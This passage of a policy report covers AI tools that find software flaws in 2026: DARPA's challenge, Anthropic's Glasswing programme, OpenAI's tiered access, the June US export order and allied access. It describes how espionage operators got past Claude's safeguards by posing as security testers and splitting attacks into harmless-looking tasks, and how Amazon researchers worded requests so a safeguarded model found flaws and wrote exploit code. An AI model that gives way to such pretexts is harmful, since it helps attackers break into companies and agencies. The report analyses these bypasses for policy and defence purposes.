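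The policy could still change what companies do abroad. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could affect about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell there. The November policy gives them a weaker incentive, since a company can keep its privately funded American customers without screening anyone. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the screening requirement to those sales.

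## AI tools that find software flaws: open release and restricted access

Microsoft's researchers could give DNA companies a fix and restrict access to the details of the attack. The builders of AI that finds software flaws can't separate defence from attack so easily, because a list of unfixed flaws helps attackers as much as the programmers who would fix them. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that anyone could download a set of these AI tools. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to a far stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

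### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. Teams had to build programs that use language models to find and patch flaws in real software without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, calls these programs cyber reasoning systems.

For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software totalling 54 million lines of code. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 68% of those planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had patched 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Because the code came from real projects, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The software's maintainers independently found and patched one of these.

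DARPA put the average cost of a task in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) at about $152. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it or assessing a bug report, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The seven competing teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure overstates the cost of normal use, because the teams were duplicating each other's work.

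Four teams published theirs on the day of the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven systems were open source. People outside the United States helped build them. The winners, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities.

A cyber reasoning system needs a language model, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 of credits to use theirs. Someone who downloads a system and connects it to a commercial model depends on a company that can refuse requests or close the account. A criminal could avoid these controls by using an open-weight model instead. The published systems may also become more powerful even if their developers release no new versions, because users can swap in a better model.

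Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had used the systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. DARPA paid them $830,000 for this from a fund of $1.4 million. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the AI would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission.

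Misuse of published code is harder to track because anyone can run it without telling its makers. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could also give attackers an advantage.

The finalists present their systems as a cheaper alternative to restricted models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the New York security company that came second, said a company might spend $50,000 or more searching its code with Claude and learn little, but Trail of Bits makes a rival tool. Other results suggest that the stronger model, Mythos Preview, finds much more. While testing it, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than three times as many as the finalists found in all their projects. The comparison is rough because DARPA paid teams at most $10,000 per project, which gave them little reason to search any one project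 thoroughly.

### Matching the model to the defender

The 2025 framework for differential access gives developers three approaches. *Promote access* means releasing a tool openly or encouraging defenders to adopt it. It suits lower-risk tools, including those that add little to what free models can already do. *Manage access* means checking who users are and controlling which functions each can use. *Deny by default* means limiting access to a few defenders, and it suits tools that could give an attacker the abilities of a national intelligence agency.

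A developer using the framework tests what a model can do and forecasts what others could build on it. The developer then rates each defender on *criticality* (how much others depend on it) and *maturity* (how well it can use and guard the tool). Defenders must be more mature to receive stronger models. A large software supplier might get controlled access to a high-risk model, while a small business gets none.

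Four example schemes show how this could work:

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote access | Many start-ups and established suppliers get early access and incentives to build products that protect critical infrastructure |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage access | Many vetted researchers can use dual-use functions, such as writing exploits, while the developer monitors them |
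| Rapid response force | Manage access | A small, trusted group of the most important defenders tries out new capabilities quickly |
| Attack testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few people use the model, but its owner tests other organisations' defences with it |

The matching rule works badly for critical organisations with weak security, such as many water utilities. The framework's remedy is to give access to the security companies and software suppliers that serve them.

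### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic did not build Mythos Preview specifically for hacking and attributes the model's hacking abilities to strong general skills in programming and reasoning. If that is right, other companies will probably produce models with similar abilities simply by building better programming assistants.

Besides the old flaw in OpenBSD, the model found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It did nearly all this work without human guidance.

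These were Anthropic's own examples, but others tested the model too. Anthropic reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Cloudflare, which protects websites, used it to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower false alarm rate than human testers.

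At first, outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws. VulnCheck pointed out that the public dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after it opened. By November, the findings had 733 entries across two widely used catalogues of software flaws, though a single flaw can have an entry in both.

### Project Glasswing from April to December

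Anthropic announced the programme with 11 launch partners, all based in the United States. They included Microsoft, Apple and Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The arrangement closely resembled the framework's rapid response force.

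Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners had at first agreed to keep their findings confidential, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A bank that found a flaw in a component used by thousands of other companies might therefore have been unable to warn them. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic changed the terms that month to let partners share what they found, including with the public. Sharing helps outsiders who can act on a warning, but a partner that publishes details before a patch exists also informs attackers.

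By then an unauthorised group had already gained access to the model, within days of its launch according to a headline from the technology site VKTR. Just Security traced the access to one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic had vetted its partners, but poor security at any company with access could expose the model. The reports describe use of the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

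In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

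A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block some high-risk requests, while Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards. A US export order interrupted access to both that month.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a different kind of sharing. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms. A hospital that could never have qualified for Glasswing could then benefit through a product it already used, as the framework had proposed for such organisations.

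In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger programme for verified security professionals. By late November, the restricted model was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 per million input tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price after the free credits ran out. The public version, Fable 5.2, is again the same model with more safeguards. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to the model itself, but by the end of 2026 it was letting the public use its strongest released model and restricting what they could ask it to do. A way to bypass the safeguards could now matter more than a stolen account, because anyone who learned the method could use it.

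### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks users' identities and then relaxes the safeguards on models that others can also use. In May 2026 it had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for a program that exploited the flaw. It wrote and tested the program for a verified defender, but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, would also run it against a live server.

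GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not design it to be much more capable. The technology site The Decoder reported that it performed about as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattack skills. If so, a model of roughly Mythos's ability was publicly available little more than two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, with only OpenAI's safeguards to prevent misuse. Any head start defenders still had over attackers depended on those safeguards working.

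OpenAI now runs the scheme under the name Daybreak. The two companies' tiers have become similar, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's current rules show:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as studying malware and checking flaws | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks to test defences | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users each | Daybreak Red, for organisations, with a few exceptions |
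| The most restricted level | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users each | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval |
| Use in services for customers | Allowed with approval, if customers can't direct the model | Not allowed under Daybreak; OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

Both companies restrict attack testing more than defensive work, but they treat their strongest models differently. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier, with safeguards that match the tier. OpenAI does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Blue members, so they have to use an older model for some tasks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, which gives the government a say over foreign applicants as well as American ones.

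OpenAI has also paid for help with repairs. Patch the Planet, which it founded with Trail of Bits, pairs security engineers with the people who maintain open-source software. A volunteer can review a proposed repair much faster than they can write one. More than 30 projects have joined, including the programming languages Python and Go, according to OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes to maintainers in the first week.

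### Requests that only look defensive

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. The group attacked about 30 companies and government agencies around the world and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

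The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a legitimate security company that was testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small jobs that looked harmless separately. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. But the deception it described is plausible, because a real security tester and a spy ask for many of the same things, and the request seldom shows whether the target's owner has agreed.

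Verification makes such a lie harder to keep up. The spies used a publicly available tool, and nobody had checked whether their security company existed. Applicants to the new programmes must prove who they are, and Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use its models to look for misuse. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

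A government could still pass many of these checks honestly. A small testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Few criminals would go to that trouble, but an intelligence agency could set up a company that does real work and meets every requirement. Anthropic says that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so keeping such a company out depends a good deal on how well its reviewers know the industry in the applicant's country.

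Giving users results instead of direct access prevents some of this deception, because someone who can only request a scan can't persuade the model to break into a company. But the results can be dangerous too. Anthropic intends its scanning product for code that the customer owns, but most companies' code contains open-source components that thousands of others use. A spy posing as an ordinary customer could learn of an unfixed flaw in one of those components and exploit it elsewhere.

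### Organisations that cannot patch in time

Even a thoroughly vetted defender gains little from a model that finds software flaws if nobody fixes them. Murphy and Stone are concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software and treat security as a low priority. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

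Murphy and Stone argue that these businesses have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small company earns $3,000 on average but takes $5,000 of expert labour, so criminals leave it alone. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, the company becomes a profitable target even though its security has not changed. Matching the security of today's best-defended companies would not be enough, because AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack.

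There are long delays before a patch even exists. For open-source software, Anthropic's models produce a list of possible flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them and judge how serious they are. Confirmed flaws go to the maintainers with a detailed report. Anthropic also sends some findings without this check, often because maintainers have asked for them. The Decoder published the totals for May, and Anthropic's dashboard gives those for November:

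| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some of the unchecked reports are false alarms.

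Reporting has fallen behind as well. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or problems that maintainers would not fix, but others were real flaws that had not yet been written up. Anthropic therefore holds a large collection of undisclosed flaws, much as the NSA did before the Shadow Brokers published its tools. Anthropic intends to report the flaws, whereas the NSA intended to use them, but either collection would be valuable to a thief.

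Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many by November from all of Anthropic's reports. More engineers would probably help these maintainers more than a better model would. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, provides credits for using Claude, which can draft patches, but a person still has to approve them.

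Users can also protect themselves while they wait for a patch. Anthropic recommends stricter default network settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs, because these help even when a patch arrives late. A country can adopt these measures without anyone's permission.

### How many defenders should have access

Those who want wider access object to private companies choosing which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new competitive advantage for security companies. Exclusion is harder to justify abroad, where most governments had not been offered access by June. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

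The best reply is that defenders can benefit from a model without using it. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. The patches that follow protect everyone who installs them. Anthropic has published a serious flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in dozens of poorer countries use to record cases of disease, and those ministries did not need access to Mythos for the flaw to be found.

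This reply is strong for widely shared software but weak for everything else. Nobody in Glasswing is likely to scan a tax system that one government commissioned for its own use, and that government may be unwilling to show its code to an American company. The government would need to run a model itself or rely on a trusted firm with access to one.

Others think access has already spread too far. The US administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations, and the reported break-in through a vendor gives that position some support. If the safeguards fail, the harm may reach organisations that had no say in the release.

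However, secrecy could have protected only a short lead. By May another company had a model of similar ability, and once an open-weight model catches up, criminals will be able to use it without Anthropic's permission. A smaller programme would have reduced the number of possible leaks, but it would also have excluded the power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June. These organisations need the most time to prepare because they can't easily shut down their systems to install a patch.

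## The June 2026 US export order and allied access

Anthropic's partners lost access to its strongest models on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released them. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5, the public model, or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, but by then US allies had seen that Washington could cut off a tool they were starting to use to defend themselves.

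### From the order to its reversal

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 access* puts it a day earlier, but Reuters, which obtained the letter, also gives Friday. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

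Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is an organisation incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The order therefore covered a French hospital, a Canadian engineer visiting New York and some of Anthropic's staff. The company's older models stayed available.

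| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Open to the public | Open to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required licences | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees | Still off | Returning to some US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the order | Off until the next day | Partners abroad still waiting |
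| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Open worldwide | Back, with no separate date given for partners abroad |

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations approved under the 26 June exemption "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 that week were American. Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government when the order ended on 30 June.

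9to5Mac reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The company also offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards so that they could test both before release.

### What officials feared

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to take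 Amazon's concerns seriously.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a method that defeated all its safeguards would have given the public the restricted version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that Amazon's method fell far short of this. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

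Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often, so the dispute made the public model slightly less useful to people who repair software.

The trouble arose partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things in this case, so the bypass would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, officials might have asked for a fix before ordering a shutdown.

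### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally apply to things that change hands, such as chips, machines and designs. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration cancelled that rule in May. Lutnick's order went further than that rule by restricting people who only sent questions to a model on someone else's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. An export control specialist told Reuters that the department had never before used its power under a 2018 law to control emerging technologies in this way.

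American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer there, the transfer counts as a *deemed export* to the engineer's home country. This rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic did so, since users see the model's answers but never its weights or code. Regulators had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 they decided that potential access to a technology is not a release.

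The government's best answer is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough use can transfer a model's abilities, the line between using a model and receiving it is less clear. But the essay in the *Harvard Law Review* points out that the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few named countries but applied it to the whole world.

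The *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent on 18 June, asked how the new use of export control powers would affect American competitiveness. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

### The case for the order

Officials had to decide before they knew how much Amazon's method could unlock. If it had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with an account could have used it to find flaws. Officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but nobody could have taken back knowledge of those flaws. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking abilities, so it had little basis for objecting when officials took the danger seriously. The shutdown's results also included the better filter and Anthropic's promise to warn the government quickly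 about serious bypasses.

That is a reasonable case for pausing Fable 5 for a few days, but a much weaker one for cutting off Mythos 5. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, and it already lacked many of Fable's safeguards, so officials learned nothing new about it from a way around those safeguards. Nationality was also a poor way to sort users. If Anthropic had been able to check it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

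The government treated Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI in similar ways, which a grudge against Anthropic can't explain. It asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released the model to a short list of approved partners on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's exemption. Some people had suspected a grudge because earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

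Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but objected that Lutnick had acted without a transparent process or written evidence. It also warned that no developer can make a model immune to every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

### How allies and defenders reacted

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director asking them to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later rose to nearly 150. The order was meant to protect the signatories from misuse of the models, but they thought it did them more harm than good.

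Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned the G7 about what the order meant for allies. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an analysis of the order by two University of Surrey researchers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), reports that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Allied businesses and public bodies had lost the models without notice. They usually had no claim under their contracts because Anthropic was obeying the law.

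The order was especially awkward for NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had reportedly joined Glasswing less than two weeks earlier. Britain was one of the few countries that Washington had allowed to evaluate Mythos early, but its users were cut off along with everyone else's.

### Allied access from July to December

Before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc reported that European governments were frustrated by the American reversals but that the summit would barely mention the subject officially. EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos. US agencies, including the NSA, were testing the model for espionage as well as defence. The US might therefore use Mythos to look for flaws in European systems while European governments were asking it for access.

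Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, was more hopeful, arguing that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

The EU published its own plan that month. According to the plan, a Council of the EU document, companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities, but other models, including open ones, can already improve Europe's defences. The European Commission's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026) lists promises to provide secure places to test models for cybersecurity and to launch a call in 2027 to set up a European capacity for evaluating them. The Commission also promises a joint effort to patch the most important open-source software faster, which Europeans can do without American permission.

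Access had widened by the autumn, mainly through OpenAI. On 17 November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was supplying cybersecurity models to NATO's central institutions through the alliance's communications agency. ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also had access, and Ukraine's digital ministry was using the models to defend civilian infrastructure, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month.

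OpenAI said NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is enough to read the 54 million lines of code in the AI Cyber Challenge final more than 500 times. But an AI agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so much of the total may be repetition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers. The figure shows heavy use, but it does not show that NATO is safer.

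ENISA's results are easier to judge. It used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have published fixes. Separately, ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects and found 88 possible flaws. The projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of them. The review covered source code, not running systems, so some of those flaws may be hard for an attacker to reach.

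By 2 December NATO was using AI to search for weaknesses in its own systems, and an official said its spending on cyber defence had risen tenfold (DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). So several of the bodies that wanted a frontier model in the summer had one by the end of the year, from another American company subject to the same export laws.

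### Does defence now depend on access?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where a model's developer is based can revoke that access. The June order proved the second claim. They write that the order took effect in days, which if anything understates its speed, since Anthropic had about an hour and a half to comply.

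The evidence for the first claim is weaker. Axios reported that the loss of the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities but gave no example. The 18-day loss may also have done little damage. Open-source maintainers already had thousands of reported flaws waiting and were patching about three a day, so a pause in finding new ones would hardly have delayed repairs. The loss would have been more serious for a company that fixes its own code quickly, or for a team investigating a break-in.

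Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is still in the future, because most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first often don't require the strongest model. A state cut off from frontier models could keep doing that work with an older or open-weight model.

The harm from an interruption depends mainly on how long it lasts. Attackers would keep improving during a long one because they can use stolen accounts, bypasses and open-weight models without any government's permission. A country that lost the best models for a year could face attacks built with tools its own defenders were not allowed to use. On 12 June, nobody outside the US government could know whether the order would last 18 days or a year. Defenders have to plan for the longer interruption, which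 makes revocable access a weakness even though the first revocation probably did limited harm.

The order may also have been a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski admit to generalising from a single case, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support their argument, as does a June 2026 presidential order that created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Allies had wider access by November, which is evidence against the argument but doesn't limit what Washington can do next time.

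### Encryption and satellite navigation

The United States has withheld a protective technology from foreigners before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell their best encryption at home, but the web browsers they exported typically used 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion such keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found one by trying keys on spare computers for eight days.

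Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its code in printed books, which the rules did not cover, and scanned it into computers in Europe. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. But many browsers and websites, including American ones, still supported the weak encryption that the old rules had required, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using it.

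This precedent fits open-weight models, which anyone can copy easily, but it is a poor guide to hosted models. Mythos 5's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, so nobody can print them in a book, and a single letter could get the model switched off worldwide. Export controls on a hosted model may therefore work much better than the encryption controls did, which makes them more tempting to use.

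Satellite navigation is the closer parallel. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Allies and rivals responded by spending tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems. Europe built Galileo, China developed BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will pay for a duplicate system when they can't fully trust an assurance.

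They regard a similar scramble for national AI as wasteful, but Galileo has had benefits. Receivers that use both Galileo and GPS are more accurate, and they kept working on GPS when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019. Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. Galileo began offering services in 2016, some 17 years after the European Commission proposed it, and was still useful because navigation satellites had changed little, whereas a frontier model that arrived that late would be worthless.

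### What smaller states can do

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown at least 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Better methods also halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. If both trends hold for three more years, a state will be able to match today's best model with about a twenty-third of the computing it takes now, but the best model by then will cost about 14 times as much to train as today's.

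The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so these projects often replace one form of dependence with another. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on working with China to get them. The EU plans four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, while one site run by the US company SpaceXAI has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much.

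Smaller states can still afford some protection. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates:

| What a state could pay for | Cost | Use in a shutdown like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps a weaker model working |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Covers specialised tasks |
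| People who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Shows which replacement is good enough |

They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model in reserve. But two American suppliers are not independent, because one government can restrict both, as OpenAI's users found in June. The other producer country is China, and few NATO agencies would send details of their networks to a Chinese company. An open-weight model run on a government's own computers avoids that problem, whoever trained it. The government should download the weights in advance, though, because the site that distributes them could also close. In July there were reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A large model also needs a lot of hardware. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example,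 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3.

None of this replaces access to the best models, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate for it. They suggest published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies. Allies have leverage because American AI companies need foreign customers and the machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands. A later administration might still break such a promise in a crisis.

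An exemption agreed in advance would be more useful than a general promise. In June the Commerce Department took two weeks to produce a list of organisations that could safely regain access to Mythos 5. If the US government and its allies had already agreed on such a list, including national cyber agencies and hospital networks, Anthropic could have kept the organisations on it connected when it cut off everyone else on 12 June.

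## China's request for access to Mythos

The June export order cut American allies off from Mythos, but Anthropic doesn't offer the model in China. In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused. A rival is a harder case than an ally, because its hospitals and banks need protection as much as anyone's, but its spies could use the same model to break into other countries' systems.

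### The request and the refusal

The request came at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute. The meeting was a *Track 2 dialogue*, in which people unofficially discuss what their governments may later negotiate. The Chinese think tank's representative pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they said no. According to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, *The New York Times* first reported the request in May and said the exchange had alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council.

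US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is the officials' judgement, but it is plausible because many Chinese think tanks have close ties to the state. A researcher might also have asked on their own initiative. Unofficial meetings make it hard to tell which happened, because they let a government learn how a company would answer without asking directly. "Access" could have meant anything from a supervised account for a bank to unrestricted use by a state agency, and these carry very different risks.

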